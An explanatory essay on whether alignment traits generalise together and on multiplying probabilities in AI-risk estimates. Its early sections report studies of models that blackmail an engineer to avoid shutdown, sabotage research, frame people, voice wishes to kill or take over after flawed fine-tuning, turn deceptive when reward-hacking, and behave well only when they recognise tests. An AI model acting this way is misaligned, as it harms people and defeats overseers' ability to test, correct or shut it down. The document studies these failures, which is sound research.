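In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. It averages the model's rate of harmful actions over three tests, where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

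| Further training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

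The advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though it looked much less like the tests. In the tests, the AI faced the dilemma itself and could act, whereas in the advice conversations it only had to talk about a dilemma the user faced. An average of 1% over three tests means no single rate was above about 3%, so one small dataset dealt with all three behaviours. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

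The model that had learned from advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores without a matching improvement on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A good test score can therefore result from either a broad change in a model or a narrow one that meets a single requirement.

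Training on text can also change a model's behaviour broadly, even when the text contains no examples of the behaviour being tested. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

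A training method that improves many traits raises the chance of meeting each requirement. While developers don't know whether it will work on a new model, it also links the requirements, as in the example of the good and bad worlds: meeting one makes meeting the others more likely, and failing one makes failing the others more likely.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their methods added up, so no single method had met every requirement. They do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its rewards if its training encouraged that. Developers would have to meet that requirement separately, by making the rewards consistent with the constitution.

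### When bad behaviour spreads

Misbehaviour can generalise too. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the existing model further) on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model's answers to unrelated questions then included statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code for educational purposes caused it.

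The flawed code did not make every answer malicious. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the original team had chosen for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got similar results with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. To find out why, they used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into millions of features, and looked for features that became more active after the bad training. One of these, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made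 the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features of this kind in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting one in a misaligned model brought its rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

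If one persona controls many traits, the effective number of requirements is low, but a single fault can damage many traits. This shared control can also help developers. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Good behaviour may also depend on a persona. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model that stops acting as its trained character might lose several good traits at once.

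However, a persona does not affect all behavior equally. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. A group of related requirements seems to have failed together, rather than all of them.

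### Two traits in 24 training runs

Schreiber and Goldstein provide data on whether alignment and truthfulness fail together. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two runs per model, and compared them with versions fine-tuned on secure code. They measured alignment with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods.

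Alignment got significantly worse in seven of the 24 runs, truthfulness in 13, and both in five. If the two failures were independent, we would expect both in 3.8 runs. Nine runs had neither failure, which gives an effective number of 1.7 for these two requirements. This estimate is rough because there were so few runs, and one more or one fewer joint failure would change it to about 1.6 or just under 2. In this experiment, keeping one good trait was only weak evidence that a model had kept the other.

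The effect also varied with model size. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in alignment in all four models it covers. This may well agree with the size pattern, since the two open models of these four had 235 and 397 billion parameters.

If training has broader effects in larger models, the effective number of requirements could fall as models grow, whereas the argument from complexity assumes that it rises. Larger models would not necessarily be safer, because the evidence for this size effect comes from training on bad behaviour, and nobody has shown that good traits also spread more widely in larger models.

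Timing and subject matter also affected the results. On average, models had learned 93% of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven misaligned runs, stopping training early would have prevented the misalignment while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. After training on reckless medical advice, by contrast, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing more of what they had learned. Seven of the 12 also became less truthful. How closely two traits are linked therefore depends on what a model is trained on and for how long.

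### Fixes that stay narrow

Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a model has to learn honesty separately for conversations, coding and negotiations, honesty counts as three requirements, and each new use adds another.

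This is compatible with the results on advice, because Kutasov and colleagues also saw narrow improvements when they trained on dilemmas resembling the tests. But it suggests that broad transfer depends on finding the right training data. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the behaviour their developers intended before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Examples of good behaviour alone therefore don't determine which other good traits a model will acquire.

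A long list of separate requirements might still be manageable if each one took little work to meet. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce, one at a time, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. The agents' best methods also worked on tests they had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

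These fixes generalised across situations, but each targeted one failure. Fixing all ten failures separately doesn't show that one model can have all ten fixes at once, because one fix could undo another. The agents could also measure their progress because researchers had already built public tests for every failure on the list, but no such test exists for some of the most important requirements.

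### Requirements that nobody can test

Developers can't safely give a model a real opportunity to seize control, so they have to infer what it would do from tests, which the model may recognise. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When researchers weakened the internal signal by which it recognised tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

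A perfect test record is stronger evidence that a model has good aims when a model with bad aims would be less likely to achieve it. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has bad aims. If such a model would recognise every test and behave well, it would pass all 24 tests, just as a well-meaning model would, so a perfect record leaves the developers' estimate at 10%. If it would instead have an independent 90% chance of recognising each test, and would misbehave in half of the tests it didn't recognise, it would have only a 29% chance of passing all 24, and a perfect record would lower the estimate to about 3%.

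Traits can also separate without deliberate deception. A model that has learned to do what its overseers would approve of may be honest, obedient and restrained as long as they can check its work. A model that values honesty for its own sake would behave the same way then. If the overseers can no longer check, the first model could lose all three traits while the second stays honest. Tests under close supervision would have shown the same strong dependence between the traits in both models.

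This is one reason encouraging results on current models don't settle the question. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. It may also get harder to check why a model behaves well. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

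Even if one success meets most requirements, a few untested ones can make overall failure likely. Suppose one disposition has a 95% chance of being right and, if it is, meets 20 of the 24 requirements. The other four are independent and arise only in situations that no test can reproduce. If each of those four has a 95% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all 24 is 77%. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of meeting all 24 falls to 6%.

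## Is it a fallacy to multiply the probabilities of many stages?

Figures such as 77% and 6% come from multiplying guesses about things nobody has observed. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, recommended avoiding this method altogether and called it the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits the fallacy by listing the stages that lead to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a misleadingly small number. The argument from complexity fits this description, with a safe AI system as the outcome and the system's requirements as the stages.

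### Six stages of doom

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, then editor-in-chief of the site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. *Multiple stage fallacy*, on the website Arbital, lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to pass: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

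By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Two more at 50% each would have left him with a 25% chance, but bettors on prediction markets put it at about 75%, and he went on to win.

His win doesn't refute the 2%, since one in fifty such forecasts should come true. The comparison in March is more informative, because it checks Silver's numbers for the last two stages against what people believed once Trump had reached them. It is still imperfect, because bettors knew how convincingly Trump had won, not only that he had, and their opinion was volatile. Political Wire's *Trump Has to Win on First Ballot* (2016) quotes Silver on prices at the betting exchange Betfair, which had fallen from about 70% to 56% by 1 April. Even 56% was more than twice Silver's 25%. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had also given Trump 70% shortly before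 the Ohio primary in March, according to the politics site Good Authority.

Silver later blamed the lack of a formal model. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that the early percentages were only "subjective odds". Silver also suggested that 10 to 12% would have been a better starting point. This range matches a rule by the mathematician Laplace, which puts the chance of a first success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). If six or eight comparable candidates had run and all had lost, the rule gives 12.5% or 10%. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Sam Wang (2016), who forecasts elections at Princeton, doubted that Silver would have revised the number if Trump had lost.

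Six equal stages give 11% if each has a 69% chance, which is about seven times the result if each has a 50% chance. Few people can tell by introspection whether they believe 50% or 69%.

### Supposing and learning

Yudkowsky first objects that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The chain rule uses the probability of each stage given that all the earlier ones have gone well. He suspects that Silver imagined the Trump of August 2015 competing for delegates in the spring, rather than a Trump who had already won the early contests. Silver knew the rule, but Yudkowsky thinks that people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see it happen.

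Silver's later forecasts fit this explanation. In early January, before the first votes in Iowa, Trump could have passed two stages at most. Passing four more at 50% each would have given him a 6% chance, but Morris reports that Silver was by then saying 12 or 13%. Silver seems to have become more optimistic about the remaining stages after watching Trump survive the autumn.

In an experiment reported in *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) asked Princeton students how likely it was that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, a particular swing state in the 1992 presidential election. One group first saw the real result in another state, a second only had to suppose that result, and a third heard nothing about another state. The average answers were 64% for those who learned the result, 53% for those who supposed it and 51% for those who heard nothing, so supposing had almost no effect.

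If a forecaster started at 51% and gave each of five later stages 53%, the product would be 2.1%, compared with 5.5% if each later stage got 64%. However, each group had only 20 students, and two similar experiments with decks of cards found no difference between the average answers of those who learned a fact and those who supposed it. Those who supposed were less accurate in all three experiments, but they gave lower probabilities only in the election experiment.

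Forecasters also have to allow that their whole way of thinking may be wrong. A trader who bets against the market on three unrelated companies and loses each time has reason to hesitate before the fourth bet, even without knowing what went wrong. Similarly, if a candidate keeps passing stages that a forecaster thought difficult, the forecaster should put more trust in people who expected the candidate to pass them.

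Suppose the forecaster's model gives each of six stages a 50% chance, a rival's model gives each a 90% chance, and the stages are independent within each model. The results depend on how much the forecaster initially trusts the rival.

| Initial trust in the rival's model | First stage | All six stages | Last two stages, after four successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.6% | 25% |
| 5% | 52% | 4.1% | 45% |
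| 20% | 58% | 12% | 66% |

Giving the rival even 5% trust hardly changes the first stage's probability but makes the overall probability 2.6 times as high. This happens for the same reason as in the example of the good and bad worlds, except that here the uncertainty is about whose judgement to trust. The bottom row is close to both Silver's revised starting point and the market prices in spring, although other choices of numbers could also produce a close match.

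This suggests that underestimated dependence between stages may be a bigger problem than overlooked routes. In many staged arguments, the outcome is unlikely unless most of the stages happen, so other routes add little to its probability. But it is hard to find good evidence that staged estimates are too low on average. A few famous failures can't establish this, because people rarely notice a 2% forecast unless the event happens.

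### Ways around a stage

Yudkowsky's second charge is that the outcome may not need every stage. He did not think this mattered much in Silver's case, but it may have. Arbital points out that Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention, which made the "Endgame" stage unnecessary. There was also a possible way around the stage before it, because a candidate without a majority of delegates could still win at a contested convention. Including both possibilities gives

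P(nomination) = P(majority) × P(nomination, given a majority) + P(no majority) × P(nomination, given no majority)

Multiplying the probabilities of the last two stages gives only the first term, the chance of winning a majority and then the nomination. If a majority made the nomination nearly certain, a 50% chance of a majority meant about a 50% chance of passing both stages, not 25%.

The betting prices on 1 April give a rough size for the second term. Bettors put the chance that the convention would need more than one ballot at 63%, which left 37% for a decision on the first. Even if Trump won in all of those cases, at least 19 points of his 56% chance of the nomination, or about a third of it, had to come from later ballots, which the six stages left out. Silver thought the two prices made little sense together, so they are evidence of what bettors believed, not of how a contested convention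 would have gone.

### Middling numbers

The third charge is that people avoid extreme probabilities. In late March, the market price implied about a 90% chance for one of the last two stages and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky points out that those numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them, especially to readers who have learned that people are wrong too often when they say 90%. But being too cautious about each stage makes a forecaster overconfident that the stages won't all happen. If every stage has a 95% chance and a careful forecaster says 85%, the forecaster's estimate for all the stages together is 61% instead of 86% with three stages, and 14% instead of 54% with twelve.

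The same habit of giving middling numbers raises the final estimate when a stage is very unlikely. Someone who says 15% when the true probability is 5% triples the product. Middling numbers therefore bias a staged estimate downwards only if most stages are more likely than they sound.

This charge fits Silver's forecast well, since he gave six very different hurdles the same probability, 50%. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Wang (2016), in *Did data journalism lose*, suspected motivated reasoning at FiveThirtyEight, which took months to retreat from the six stages although Trump kept leading in the polls. Motivated reasoning could explain why the forecast changed slowly, but Silver's dislike of a candidate would not make his original reasoning wrong.

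### Is the method to blame?

Yudkowsky also attacked the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, he thought it unlikely that reviving someone as a computer simulation would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had looked for other ways cryonics could work but considered them negligible. He also said he was not a motivated sceptic, since he had hoped cryonics would work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

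He conceded one mistake, which he corrected in a second version. The first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that Kaufman could still have underestimated the later stages. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and stay frozen successfully. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make research on revival more likely. It is hard to account for every such explanation across some 30 probabilities, so an estimate may not be conditional even if a footnote says it is.

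The chain rule is a theorem, so if a staged estimate is wrong, at least one probability is wrong or at least one stage is unnecessary. "Fallacy" is therefore a poor name for the method. Another reader complained that the name conflates splitting an event into stages with making particular mistakes while doing so. Critics can use the name to dismiss an estimate by counting its stages, without showing which number is wrong.

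### "And" and "or"

Psychologists have mostly found the opposite error in people who judge a combination of events as a whole. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Even among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the same mistake when they rated both statements.

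Professional forecasters showed the same bias at a conference in 1982. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and the average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and the average was 0.47%. Each forecaster saw only one question, so none contradicted themselves, but adding the invasion made a less probable scenario seem about three times as likely.

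A causal link between two events seems to make people more likely to judge, wrongly, that both together are more probable than one alone. When students compared "Mr. F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr. F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58% thought the second more probable. When the man over 55 was someone else, the share fell to 29%. People notice that the events are connected, but overestimate how much the connection raises the probability of both.

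People make a related mistake with gambles. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973), people chose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events. Their judgements of the series leaned towards the probability of its parts, so they overestimated the chance that all of several events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. For example, if 90% of the marbles in a bag are red, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row, replacing the marble each time, is 48%, but someone whose judgement leans towards 90% will prefer this bet to a fair coin toss. If only 10% are red, the chance of drawing red at least once in seven draws is 52%, but someone whose judgement leans towards 10% will prefer the coin toss.

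These findings don't contradict Yudkowsky. They concern people who judge the probability of a combination directly, whereas a staged estimate is made by judging each stage and multiplying. The same person could overestimate the probability of a detailed story when judging it as a whole, then underestimate it after splitting the story into stages and giving each a middling probability.

### Why a list changes the estimate

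Listing the parts of an event can change how likely people think it is, even before anyone multiplies probabilities. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) found that people consider an event more likely when its description lists the possibilities it includes. Death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" sounds more probable than death from "a natural cause", although they mean the same. Listing the possibilities within the alternative makes the original event seem less likely.

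Each stage in a list is also a way for the outcome not to happen. A title such as "Six Stages of Doom" draws attention to six of these possible failures, so the reader may start to doubt the outcome even without seeing a number.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied this with diagrams of things that could go wrong, such as the reasons a car might not start. Splitting one branch into two made people consider it more important, but adding detail had only small effects overall. A larger problem was that people hardly noticed when whole branches were missing. This supports the second charge against staged estimates, because readers of a list of stages may not notice that it omits another route.

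### Does splitting a forecast help?

Kaufman's best evidence for the method comes from business. Companies often estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates for each step. If 20% of visitors put something in their basket and 25% of those go on to pay, 5% of visitors buy. Kaufman reports that such estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate. But the 25% is a conditional probability that the company measures among people who have already filled a basket, and it can repeat the measurement. A forecaster who estimates the fifth stage of a unique event has no data on cases that passed the first four.

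A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters also split questions "all the time". This suggests that skilled forecasters can use the method without much harm, although we can't tell from one person's recollection how much it contributed to their success.

Knowing the probabilities of individual events better doesn't necessarily make people better at combining them in their heads. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave people more experience with the individual events. Their estimates for combinations then followed the true probabilities more closely, but were still too high. Writing out the multiplication should remove that error, but it can't correct errors in the probabilities being multiplied.

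### The mirror image

An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion requires several things to all be true, and disjunctive if any one of several things would be enough. The multiple-stage fallacy makes an outcome look unlikely by listing many stages, and listing many routes to an outcome can similarly make it look likely.

Suppose someone names eight routes to a disaster and gives each a 15% chance. The sum is 120%, which can't be a probability. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 73%. If a single underlying fact determines whether they all lead to disaster or none do, the chance is 15%. People are also reluctant to give a very low probability to a route they have just described, which can inflate the total. If ten independent routes each have a true chance of 1%, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 9.6%, but a forecaster who gives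 each route 5% gets 40%.

The two errors are the same. Avoiding the disaster means avoiding all eight routes to it, and the 27% chance of doing so comes from multiplying eight 85% chances together. This calculation is a staged estimate of safety, and it has every weakness of Silver's estimate. The argument from complexity has the same form, because each requirement for safety adds a way to fail.

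However, people who don't write a list tend to make the opposite mistake. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often consider "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone. Naming the routes can correct this, but it can also make people overestimate. Among 32 men who had planned searches for missing people, those who first considered five ways the missing person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. Whether that made them more accurate depends on how much they had underestimated it before. Disjunctive arguments are also harder to check, since people often say there are many ways for something to happen without giving a number.

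### Checking a staged estimate

A few questions can reveal most of these errors, whether the stages lead to a disaster or to safety:

- Could the outcome happen without this stage? If so, the estimate needs a second term for that route, as with the contested convention.
- What would explain success at all the earlier stages? A forecaster can imagine reading the news that they have gone well, write down the likeliest reasons, and only then estimate the next stage. If the last stage has the same probability as it would have had on its own, the forecaster should be able to say why the earlier successes are no evidence about it.
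- Does the answer change when two stages become one? Someone who gives "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame" 50% each, but gives the pair 50% as well, has contradictory beliefs.
- Do the chances of success and failure add up to 100%? Estimating success from its stages and failure from its routes, on separate days or by separate people, shows how much the lists themselves are influencing the numbers.
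- How much does a small change matter? Moving all six of Silver's stages up or down by ten percentage points gives anything from 0.4% to 4.7%, so the result supports "unlikely" much better than it supports "2%".
- Does a simpler method give a similar answer? Past cases or a market price can be wrong too, but a sevenfold difference needs an explanation.

A staged estimate also implies predictions that people can check before the final outcome is known. In August 2015, Silver's numbers implied that Trump would have a 25% chance if he got through four stages. Anyone who thought 25% was too low for a candidate who had just won most of the early contests could have objected then, seven months before the markets contradicted that figure.

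## Do multiplied estimates show that AI catastrophe is unlikely, or likely?

Writers have multiplied probabilities to reach both conclusions. Those who list the steps leading to an AI catastrophe get low estimates, such as 5% or 2.6%. Nate Soares instead listed what has to go right for humanity to survive, and he puts the chance of ruin above 90%. The result depends on which outcome the writer splits into stages and on the probability given to each stage.

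### Six premises for catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to existential catastrophe by 2070 (roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be) into six premises. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. These systems also make plans and understand how power over people would help those plans. Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked for outside reviews, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects the reviewers' own figures. Ten of the twelve listed reviewers gave answers that can be compared premise by premise.

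| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 10% to 90% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% to 80% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% |
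| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5% to 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% |

The product is 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. This needn't reflect a large change of mind, because adding eight percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises would double the product. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, and the total ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for every premise.

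The 5% estimate is low partly because of doubt about timing. The first two premises are that someone will be able to build such systems by 2070 and that there will be strong motivation to do so. If both are assumed true, the probabilities of the remaining four premises multiply to 9.9%.

Carlsmith himself discussed the multiple-stage fallacy. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, for example if someone built such a system out of scientific curiosity. He therefore called the product a lower bound and added a percentage point or two. But the product is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are not too high.

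He also wrote a version with three premises to see whether the number of premises mattered. He gave 65% to feasibility, 35% to the difficulty of alignment and 20% to the resulting catastrophe, which again multiply to about 5%. This is only weak evidence that splitting the argument into six steps didn't distort his estimate, because he was used to thinking in those steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent. He also pointed out that an argument with few premises can hide how many things must be true for its conclusion to hold.

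In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of the three-premise version. Their product is 77%, which he thought was too low, partly because he suspected he had not allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy. His total is 17 times Carlsmith's from the same three premises, so the number of stages can't explain the gap. The gap comes from their different estimates for feasibility (a factor of 1.3), the difficulty of alignment (2.7) and what follows from misaligned systems (4.8).

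### Answers that go together

The reviewers' answers to different premises were far from independent. Across the ten reviewers, the correlation between the third premise (alignment is hard) and the fifth (the damage grows until humanity loses power) is 0.81. It is still 0.68 without David Thorstad, who gave the lowest answer to both. The correlation between strong incentives and trillion-dollar damage is 0.64. But reviewers who thought the systems were more likely by 2070 tended to see weaker incentives to build them, with a correlation of −0.44. All of these figures are imprecise because there were only ten reviewers.

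A correlation between people's opinions suggests that a general outlook, such as confidence that institutions respond well to danger, affects several answers at once, although it doesn't show that the events themselves are dependent. If an outlook does affect the answers in this way, a forecaster who imagines the early premises coming true should also imagine having less confidence in that outlook, an update people find hard to make.

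The correlation also matters when combining the reviews. Nine reviewers gave estimates for all six premises. Multiplying their average estimates gives 5.6%, but multiplying each reviewer's own estimates and then averaging the nine products gives 11%. The first method mixes one reviewer's worry about alignment with another's confidence that people will regain control, so it obscures the reviewers who expect most things to go wrong.

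Multiplying a person's estimates for each stage can give a different probability from that same person's overall estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The difference could reflect his worry about the multiple-stage fallacy or routes to catastrophe outside the six premises. A panel of superforecasters answered the same questions in 2023. Their combined answers multiply to 0.2%, while their combined overall estimate was 1%.

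### Multiplying a spread of opinions

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, reports a survey of 42 people about a version of Carlsmith's premises. The questions assumed that someone invents AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The average answers multiply to 18.7%, but the essay's headline estimate is 1.6%.

The author drew one respondent's answer to each of the six premises at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%. A single low answer pulls the product down, and a high answer can't offset it because no answer can exceed 100%. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

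The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the totals, not the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.1% risk and the other with a 40% risk. The geometric mean is 2%, but the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, which is the figure to use for a bet. In the simulation, the ordinary average of the totals should again be about 18.7%, because the expected product of independent draws is the product of their averages. Adding uncertainty about each premise therefore kept the overall chance the same but spread it unevenly, over many low-risk combinations and a few very dangerous ones.

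The author uses this spread to argue that we should find out which kind of world we live in. That is reasonable advice, but the simulated worlds combine different people's opinions, and perhaps nobody holds some of those combinations.

Drawing each answer separately also treats the premises as independent, and the author admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If pessimists tend to be pessimistic about every premise, keeping each respondent's six answers together would produce more totals near both extremes and raise the ordinary average, as it did for Carlsmith's reviewers.

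The geometric mean, however, would stay the same. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are paired. So the 1.6% can't reflect any dependence between the answers.

The combined estimate can also depend heavily on one person. Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's premises multiply to about one in 4.5 million. Leaving him out raises the ordinary average of the nine reviewers' overall estimates from 11% to 13%, and their geometric mean from 1.2% to 4.7%.

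The survey also asked for the overall risk directly, and the average answer was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from the stages. Splitting the question seems to have lowered these people's estimates only slightly, but they answered both versions in one survey and may have tried to be consistent.

### Five things that could prevent disaster

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a multi-stage estimate to criticise the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. He named five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI and estimated a probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones had failed.

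| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Roughly current training methods make them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods succeed | 70% | 30% |
| Near misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

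The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog considers this risk appalling, but far below the book's near-certainty.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this estimate is an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had expected this objection and wrote, "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He added that people make the opposite mistake too, not multiplying when they should. He also argued that a candidate in Silver's forecast who had passed the first three stages would very likely pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that had given no warning might still be unable to defeat humanity.

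Harms answered that stating the condition is not enough, and looked at the reasons behind the numbers. To support the third stage, Bentham's Bulldog mentions steering an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. But anyone who has reached that stage must already assume that such training has failed.

In the comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong version of the reply, a reader objected that Harms had read the second stage too narrowly, because Bentham's Bulldog wrote "RLHF" but meant current alignment methods in general. Harms partly conceded the point. The broader reading weakens his arguments against RLHF but strengthens the charge of double counting, because if the second stage covers more methods, fewer are left to succeed in the third.

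A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that alignment is easy, in which case current and more sophisticated methods each have a 95% chance of working. Otherwise alignment is hard, and each has a 20% chance. Current methods then have a 70% chance of working, as Bentham's Bulldog estimates. But if they fail, there is an 89% chance that alignment is hard, so the more sophisticated methods have only a 28% chance of working instead of 70%. With his other numbers unchanged, the chance of catastrophe rises from 2.6% to 6.2%.

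Harms suggested merging the two stages. To be consistent, Bentham's Bulldog would then have to give a 91% chance that alignment succeeds at either stage. Someone who instead found 70% more natural for the merged stage would get a total of 8.6%.

Harms pointed out that the fourth stage has five steps of its own: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance that all five succeed is 33% instead of 60%, and the chance of catastrophe becomes 4.4%. But this estimate also multiplies stages and gives each one the same middling number. People frightened enough to unite against an AI would probably also be more willing to ban the technology, so 33% is probably too low if each step has an 80% chance on its own.

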